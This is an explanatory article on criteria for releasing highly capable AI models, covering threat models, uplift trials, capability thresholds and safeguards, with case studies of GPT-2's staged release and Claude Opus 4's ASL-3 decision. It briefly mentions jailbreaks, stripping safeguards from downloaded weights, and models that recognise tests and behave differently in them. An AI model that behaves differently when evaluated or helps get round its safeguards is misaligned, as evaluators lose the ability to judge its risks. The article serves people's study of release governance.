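# Criteria for releasing highly capable AI models: threat models, capability tests and the limits of release control

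## What a release criterion is and what it must contain

A release criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for what evidence permits or forbids releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in a given form. When companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta finish training a large general-purpose model, they have to decide who may use it. Since 2026 the US government has taken part in some of these decisions. A model that finds security holes for a hospital's engineers will find them just as well for a criminal who wants to lock the hospital out of its records, and the developer often cannot tell who is asking. Release control means deciding who may use a model, when and in what form, to prevent that kind of harm.

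### Four forms of release

A developer can make a finished model available in four broad ways, and the important difference for a release criterion is how much control the developer keeps. In internal use, only the company's own staff work with the model. Trusted access opens it to vetted organisations or people. General release offers it to the public through a service that the developer runs and can switch off. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a finer scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (revised April 2026) adds a trial on a small percentage of users before a wider launch.

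| Form | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use, if it keeps logs | Anything | The whole model, at once |
| Trusted access | Requests, answers and who is asking | Safeguards and model version, customer by customer | Access for one customer or for all |
| General release | Requests and answers; identities only as far as it checks them | Safeguards and model version, for everyone at once | The service, though not the answers it has already given |
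| Open weights | Almost nothing once a copy runs on someone else's machine | Only future versions, which nobody has to install | Nothing |

The release in the last row is difficult to control. Hosting sites can take down a downloadable model, which deters casual misusers, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, determined people can still find a copy and remove its safeguards with some further training. General release also varies in how much control the developer keeps. A developer gives up some control by offering a service that lets customers train the model on their own data, and Meta tests such a service against much the same adversaries as a downloadable model.

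### The basic terms

Any release criterion starts from a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause what harm, by which steps, and how the model would help. In one of Meta's threat models, small groups with low or moderate skill use a model to master complex chemical or biological procedures. A capability evaluation then tests what the model can do, in this context chiefly its dangerous abilities. In a typical evaluation, the model must break into a specially prepared computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. The score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability so that a low score reflects real inability. A tester who gives the model hacking software, retrains it to stop refusing and allows ten attempts at each task will learn far more than one who asks once and accepts a refusal.

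Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured it among people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. On tasks that took some of them up to 13 hours, those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were apparently poor at eliciting the models' full capabilities, so a more practised user might gain more.

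*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in computer security. The study matched 40 people in pairs, mainly on experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI model. All 40 probed a test network for eight hours, and those with the model found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines. Running alone for the same time, in a single attempt, the model gained no foothold on any internal machine. A release criterion needs tests of both the model alone and people using it, because testing only the model would have missed what people could do with it here, while testing only the assisted novices in the biology study would have underrated the model.

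A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Meta, for instance, finishes harder tests before it releases a model that solves at least 75% of simple break-in tasks in any one category, with ten attempts at each. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing a released model. One example is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a technique that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block, for example by placing a forbidden request inside a story. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities, tests, thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under one in 2025.

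Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. A model that repeats a method from a standard textbook adds almost none. Marginal risk falls as more substitutes become available. A substitute is another way to get a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, stolen weights or resold access. The idea comes up most often with downloadable models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss of 2025. If every developer measures only against what is already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this problem but puts a careful developer at a disadvantage when its rivals have already released something comparable.

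### Six parts, and what fails without them

A usable criterion has six parts: a threat model, a test tied to a step in that threat model, a threshold fixed before anyone knows the result, the safeguards required above that threshold, a named decision-maker, and a rule for review or withdrawal. Few existing frameworks come close to meeting this standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

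Without a threat model, testers measure whatever is easy to measure. If a model passes a virology exam, nobody can tell whether that matters, because nobody has written down where a would-be attacker gets stuck. Stelling and colleagues found concrete scenarios or causal pathways in only two frameworks, those of Meta and the AI company xAI. A company can also have a good threat model but no test that matches it, for example if it worries about attacks on corporate networks but tests its models with quiz questions. Quiz questions also become less useful over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

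If nobody sets the threshold before testing, the people who want to launch the model can decide what the result means. Frameworks typically use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", but without a stated amount, even a doubling could be judged meaningful or not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no threshold for cyberattacks in Anthropic's framework of February 2026. OpenAI's threshold was based on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the extra harm expected from it, so one model could exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Developers reply that the science of testing is too young for fixed numbers, and for that reason Meta has no standard set of tests for every model. This is a fair reason to revise a threshold between one model and the next, but not to choose one after seeing the score.

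A threshold with no safeguards attached obliges nobody to act. *After Mythos*, an article by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, reports an allegation that GPT-5.3-Codex triggered OpenAI's own "high" rating for cybersecurity risk and that OpenAI released it without certain safeguards that critics thought the rating required. Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak rate. Meta has since offered one as an illustration. On a set of questions that could support the making of biological weapons, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreaks. Anyone with the questions and the jailbreaks can check whether a model meets this standard, but it is lax, since a model could give unsafe answers to six in ten jailbroken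 requests and still pass.

A release criterion must give someone the power to refuse a release. In most of the twelve frameworks, it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and phrases such as "may consider" made even a pause in development optional. An employee with doubts then has no particular person to persuade, and the launch goes ahead by default. Meta, however, now names its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk.

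A rule for review or withdrawal deals with what testers could not know when they tested the model, such as a new jailbreak or better software tools around it. Without such a rule, the original decision stands by default. The rule should also cover changes to the criterion. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for its most serious category of model, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for the category below. The same revision made those categories easier to enter, because a model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to an attack rather than "uniquely enable" one. It is debatable whether the policy became weaker or stronger overall, but outsiders can debate it because Meta published a log of the changes. Stelling and colleagues had complained that some companies softened their commitments without clear justification.

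### An invented example

Suppose a company has a finished model that may help novices attack small companies' networks. Its draft criterion reads: "We will not release a model that gives meaningful uplift to malicious cyber actors unless appropriate safeguards are in place." Two honest managers could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions, because the criterion doesn't specify who the actors are, what they could already do, how much uplift is meaningful or what makes a safeguard appropriate.

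To do better, the company writes down the attack. A person with no security training wants to hold a small firm's files to ransom. He must get into an office computer, gain an administrator's rights on it, take over the file server, and encrypt the files before anyone notices. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure:

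P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Say the novice's chances without the model are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The product is 0.008, or 8 successes in 1,000 attempts. A model that makes the encryption certain to work, raising 0.8 to 1, lifts the total only to 10 in 1,000. A model that raises the chance of taking over the server from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts it to 40. The test therefore belongs at the server, and the company rewrites its criterion:

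1. Threat model: an untrained person, acting alone, tries to hold a small firm's files to ransom by the four steps above.
2. Test: 200 adults without security training, split at random into two equal groups, get eight hours on a copy of a small firm's network. They start with an administrator's rights on one office computer and must take over the file server. One group has the internet and the best AI model already on sale. The other also has the new model, retrained so that it does not refuse. The new model makes ten further attempts alone.
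3. Threshold: the model is below it only if all ten solo attempts fail and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' success rates ends below 15 percentage points. The company publishes this figure before testing starts.
4. Safeguards: above the threshold, the company does not publish the weights. General release requires a classifier good enough that an outside team, using any jailbreak it can find, gets useful answers to at most 2% of 500 secret attack requests. Until then the model goes to trusted access only.
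5. Decision-maker: the chief safety officer, whom the document names, signs or refuses. Only the board can overrule a refusal, and it must publish its reasons.
6. Review: the company repeats the tests at every major upgrade and at least every six months. It ends general release within 24 hours if the 2% limit no longer holds.

In the test, 10 of 100 people take over the server without the new model and 30 of 100 do so with it. The difference of 20 points (interval about 9 to 31) puts the model above the threshold, even though all ten of its solo attempts fail. The outside team then gets useful answers to 31 of the 500 requests, or 6.2%, so the company releases the model only to vetted security firms. After more work on the classifier, the count falls to 7, or 1.4%, and the chief safety officer signs the general release. Two months later, a hobbyist posts a new jailbreak. The team tries it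 and gets 60 useful answers, and the company closes the public service that day.

The number of participants affects how large an increase in success the company can rule out. With ten people in each group and one success in each, the interval would extend to about 26 points, so the company could rule out very little. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. The rewritten criterion also allows risk creep, because the comparison group always has the best model on sale. Four successive models could each add three points and pass, raising novices' success rate from 10% to 22%. A third group, restricted to the tools of some fixed year, would detect this increase but require another hundred volunteers.

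### What "verifiable" demands

A criterion is verifiable if an outsider could repeat the test, or if an independent body has done so. A university could rebuild the network in the example and recruit the volunteers, but it would still need the retrained model and the secret requests, which only the company has. Publishing everything is a poor solution because attackers could learn from a full set of attack tests. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. The remaining option is to give an independent tester confidential access and the freedom to publish the verdict. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision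 that a risk is acceptable.

An independent tester can confirm that the difference was 20 points, but repeating the test will not settle whether 15 was the right threshold, because that is a judgment about how much harm other people should have to bear. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) therefore objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for what the tests miss. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also holds that the final decision on acceptable risk needs public debate.

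## GPT-2 in 2019, withheld without a defined threshold

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. Hugh Zhang's essay against the decision, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), noted that no AI laboratory had refused to open its work in the name of safety before. Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions while it and its partners studied the risks. It named the harms it feared and published what the studies found, but it never said in advance which finding would stop the next release.

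### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue an opening line for a page in fairly coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but on other topics the model might make errors such as describing a fire burning under water.

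OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The company therefore published only a small version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit who could do so at first and give the field time for discussion. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

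In that announcement, OpenAI reported no test of any of the four misuses. It measured language skills, such as predicting the next word of a long passage, where GPT-2 scored 63% and people score above 95%. The evidence of danger was sample texts and one demonstration, in which a version of GPT-2 trained further on Amazon reviews wrote new reviews with a chosen star rating.

### Four releases in nine months

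In May OpenAI turned its one-off decision into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish the model in increasing sizes and study the effects between releases, while sharing the larger versions privately with selected research partners. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the largest version to 5 November.

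| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Main grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | The full model might enable misuse at scale |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Less fluent than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Half | No malicious use found so far, and several beneficial uses |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | Little gain in credibility over the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

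OpenAI released every version as open weights, so it could still control only the size and date of the next one. In May it listed the factors it had weighed, among them how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others might replicate the model, any signs of real-world use, and demand for beneficial uses. It attached no number to any of them and said it remained uncertain about some.

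### The evidence between the steps

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University studied whether readers believe GPT-2's text. In the first results, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72% figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In its August post releasing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

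Researchers at Cornell then asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. OpenAI concluded that the last increase, 0.19 points, was small, which made it more inclined to release the full model. But the increase over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large. This is an early instance of the risk creep described above, in this case with OpenAI's own earlier release as the baseline.

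Detection was the main defence on offer. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell the full model's output from ordinary web pages, and it caught about 95% of the generated text. In August the company had said that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds catches 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI accepted that its detector was too weak to work alone and said platforms would also need human judgment, public education and data about the sender. It still counted detection as a reason to publish, since researchers with the full model could build better detectors.

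For the study of extremism, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 further on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that these versions could produce propaganda for each. Automated detectors did poorly on this text, although they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. OpenAI concluded that extremists could adapt GPT-2 for misuse, but released the full weights that make such adaptation possible. The study showed that the misuse was feasible but did not measure uplift. Measuring it would require a comparison with extremists who write their own propaganda, and they already seem to produce plenty.

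Finally, OpenAI looked for real-world misuse. By August it had found none, and it had seen people use the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). In November it reported some online discussion of spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases. The lack of known cases is weak evidence because nobody can monitor a downloaded model, competent propagandists hide their work, and the search could only cover versions weaker than the one OpenAI was about to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

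### No result that would have stopped a release

OpenAI came closest to a stopping rule in August 2019, when it said it planned to release the full model within a few months but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could "change this". It did not specify which findings or how much malicious use. OpenAI released the full model in November, although by then it had a demonstration that the model could produce extremist propaganda, and its detector fell short of what it had said was needed.

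OpenAI's own figures would have supported opposite decisions under two defensible release rules. The full model would have passed a rule that permitted release if credibility rose by less than half a point over the previous version, but failed one that forbade release until detectors reached 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI had not committed to either rule, so its evidence could not settle whether to release the model.

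Other parts of a criterion were also missing. In its February announcement, OpenAI named harms but did not explain how a disinformation campaign works, what it costs with hired writers, or which step GPT-2 would help with. It also named no one with the power to refuse a release. But hardly anyone had tried to test a language model for misuse by February 2019, so a threshold chosen then would have been little better than a guess. That excuse was weaker by August, because OpenAI had its first credibility results and knew how accurate it wanted a detector to be.

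OpenAI also chose the partners who studied the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

### The critics and the reply

Many researchers thought OpenAI was using the claim of danger to get publicity. On his blog Approximately Correct, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good work but "science-as-usual", a step that dozens of equally strong groups might take within a month or two. He asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model if that was so. He reported that another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, had accused the company of using the claim of danger as clickbait. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo before the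 announcement, a practice The Next Web described as normal. Lipton acknowledged that OpenAI's worry might also be sincere.

Zhang objected that withholding GPT-2 would hurt research, because scientists in the field build on one another's published code and need it to check striking results. If an influential laboratory stopped publishing, others might follow. He also argued that secrecy is the wrong defence against tools that deceive, because public awareness limits the damage they do, as it did with photo editing. Awareness gives no such protection against nuclear weapons. GPT-2 also made obvious mistakes, such as giving the unicorns in its showcase story one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

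In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), Eric Zelikman argued that a fake comment does not need to be coherent at length. Someone had flooded a US regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, which were detected because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word every comment differently. Zelikman also argued that people cannot treat all text with the suspicion they now apply to photographs, because they communicate mostly through text and speech. His account of the threat seems better than OpenAI's because it identifies a step the model would help with, which is avoiding repetition.

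Zelikman also argued more broadly that the field should practise on a low-stakes case, and OpenAI made a similar argument. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI had to create them because it had none. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research body to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. Lipton disagreed, replying to a reader that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

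The episode had some value as practice. OpenAI tried out research partnerships, wrote a legal agreement for sharing unreleased models, and persuaded several other groups to think about publication. It did not practise the harder task of making a decision by a standard set beforehand. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

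### How others reproduced the model

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019), a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that copying the model would cost about $50,000, and perhaps double with trial and error. GPT-2's predecessor had needed 8 graphics processors for a month, so he assumed a model ten times the size would need about 80, or ten rented servers at roughly $5,300 each. He expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

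The first attempts to reproduce GPT-2 showed that money and hardware were not quite enough. Connor Leahy, an outside programmer, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. In *Addendum* (2019), he reported that his model was far worse than OpenAI's. On one test of predicting words in long passages, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. He thought the faults were easy to fix, but he decided not to publish the model, partly because it might help someone else build a stronger one more quickly.

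Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling got further. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google. Their model came close to GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they ran, and they put its weights online in August 2019. They argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text.

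Up to that point the delay had worked better than Howard or Lipton expected. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that develops language software, and the team behind Grover had also adopted staged releases. The delay lasted about six months because other people cooperated. After August it can have prevented very little, since anyone could download the students' version. OpenAI still waited until November. It said that larger models had come out in the meantime and that it was finishing the process to provide a complete test case.

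A delay can fail through a leak as well as through copying. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, which leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman. Serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy protects nobody for long and that defenders need to know about an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison holds in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They considered only deliberate misuse and left aside the general benefits of open science, which might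 still justify a publication that is bad for security.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, or if they cannot understand or apply it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to produce it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. The ideas in a paper help experts, code helps people with less skill, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

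For defenders, the same two questions apply, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread. The answers are favorable for software flaws. A programmer can often write a fix in weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The design of a uranium centrifuge is at the other extreme, because it greatly helps someone make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a shelter.

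Shevlane and Dafoe judged that publishing much AI research would be worse for security than disclosing software flaws, because AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can remove. Detectors give limited protection because attackers can discard whatever a detector catches. When the Grover team filtered its model's articles in this way, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

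The effect of withholding GPT-2's weights depends largely on which attackers one considers. Howard thought the most likely attacker was a foreign state, which could easily spend $100,000, and that withholding the weights would therefore mainly hinder defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe responded to this kind of argument by saying that one should count all potential wrongdoers, including the many with less money and talent. The published weights made a real difference to those people in 2019, but not for long, because by 2024 training a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20, as Willison noted.

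They also rejected the argument that a release is justified because someone else will soon publish the same thing. They held that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group in 2019 had considered only the marginal risk of its own release, each could have used the others to justify releasing, and none would have waited. But a rule for the whole field protects people only while the whole field follows it, and in August 2019 it took only two students with borrowed computers to publish their own version of the withheld model.

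## Claude Opus 4 in 2025, released under a written capability threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was following a written policy that tied safeguards to a capability threshold and named who would judge whether a model had reached it. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards because it could not rule out through testing that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although it never established that the model had.

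### Release as an if-then rule

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind later published a Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company promises to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches a stated level of ability. A company can make this promise long before anyone knows when a model will reach that level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published the day Opus 4 launched, pointed out that the promises were voluntary because the US had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

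Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It groups safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of Anthropic's earlier models ran under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse harmful requests and securing them against opportunistic thieves. The policy requires ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, decide whether a model meets this threshold. Before a release they must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but they don't need approval from either.

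The policy also requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is at the High level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model is at the Critical level if it could open up a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

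Google DeepMind's version 2.0 included a threshold for models that speed up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and named three internal councils involved in governance. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 dropped the figure and the names. It refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider can no longer tell who decides.

### The threat model and the people who judged it

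Anthropic mainly worried that people with roughly an undergraduate science degree might use a model to cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic. Biosecurity specialists told the company that such a project takes a long time and a lot of knowledge and skill, and tends to fail at one or more bottleneck steps. A single fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, therefore adds little, but a model that helps someone past the difficult steps over many conversations could add much more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) leaves out the specific scenarios because publishing them might encourage attempts.

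Anthropic compared the help a model gives with what people could do using 2023 tools. This fixed baseline avoids the risk creep described earlier. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic itself tested only for biological ones. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks. It relied for nuclear and radiological risks on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level results with the company.

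Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the tests of Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, describes how the company made its decision. One internal team tested the models and wrote a report, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. The testers examined versions from several points in training, including some without safety training, and reported the scores of all of them. This was cautious because an intermediate version sometimes did better than the final one.

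### The results

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps. The control group averaged 25% (± 13 points). The Opus 4 group averaged 63% (± 13), or 2.53 times the control score, and the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% (± 11), or 1.70 times. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

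Anthropic had calculated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but the groups were so small that this is weak evidence of acceptable risk. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. It did not publish the analysis behind that threshold, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold was strict or lax.

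Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also red-teamed the models for three days, questioning them as an adversary might. Anthropic asked them to judge whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk, but set no numerical threshold. The experts found substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testers said Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

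| Test of Opus 4 | Line set by Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | At most 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 already was |
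| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Expert red-teaming | None; a written judgment | Substantially increased risk in some parts |

Opus 4 scored above the threshold on one virology task, well below it on the weapons questions, and close to it in the uplift trial. Anthropic had set thresholds for most of the tests but had published no rule for combining the results, so the overall verdict was a matter of judgment. That judgment was easier because the company only had to decide whether it could confidently rule out that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold.

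### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Anthropic uses two kinds of test. Rule-out tests are meant to show that a model is below a threshold. They consist of tasks that any model above the threshold should manage, so failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Passing doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because the tasks are usually easier than a real attack. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. They require consistent success on harder, more realistic tasks and usually involve a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, which are cheaper and easier to run.

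Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, but did not rule out that it had reached the ASL-3 threshold. Its uplift trial could hardly have shown that the model had reached ASL-3. The control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the ratio of the two groups' scores would have been 4, below the 5 that marked significant risk.

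Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, above the 50% cutoff for ruling the threshold out. Anthropic said the model remained below the rule-in line, which is a weaker claim than ruling the threshold out. It also had other evidence. Red-teamers found only modest improvement, and the uplift trial showed a small effect, though the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. The decision may well have been right, but Anthropic applied the same policy to two models with inconclusive scores and reached opposite results, which an outsider could not have predicted from the written thresholds.

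The tests also mattered less to the outcome than the if-then rule suggests. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 earlier in the year, Anthropic had already decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not they proved necessary, to get practice with them before it had to rely on them. The threshold helped by giving the company a reason to build the safeguards early. But because they were ready in time, the case didn't test whether Anthropic would delay a finished model that had crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

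### What each kind of test can prove

The simplest assessment is a comparison with earlier models. Under version 2.2, Anthropic ran its full set of tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and refine models. Because the comparison is with the last fully tested model, small improvements add up and eventually trigger a new round of tests. The company can use the comparison to establish that little has changed since a model it judged safe, but not to determine whether a model that has changed a lot is dangerous.

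Tests of bottleneck skills examine the steps where attackers usually fail. In the long virology tasks, for example, a model had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeded only if it got every subtask right. If a model fails, that obstacle probably remains, but even if it succeeds, a novice may still fail in the laboratory, where the work depends on manual skill that people learn by practice. Most experts Anthropic surveyed thought this tacit knowledge was important, but some thought its role as a barrier might be overstated.

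In a simulated threat, experts play the attacker with the model's help, or the model itself attempts a long sequence of steps. These exercises can uncover dangers that nobody thought to put in a question set, and they show how a model fails as well as how often. But without a control group, they cannot measure how much the model contributed to any success.

An uplift trial has a control group, so it comes closest to measuring what a threshold such as "significantly help" describes. But such trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic's ended with a written plan rather than an actual weapon. The company said it was unsure how uplift in written plans translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

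Weak elicitation can undermine any of these tests, and it makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A tester who allows one attempt would place it comfortably under a 50% rule-out line. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

which is above an 80% rule-in line. An attacker who can recognise a good answer can keep trying, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Version 2.2 therefore required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal it, to test versions without safety training, and to consider what attackers could gain from better prompts, further training and additional software.

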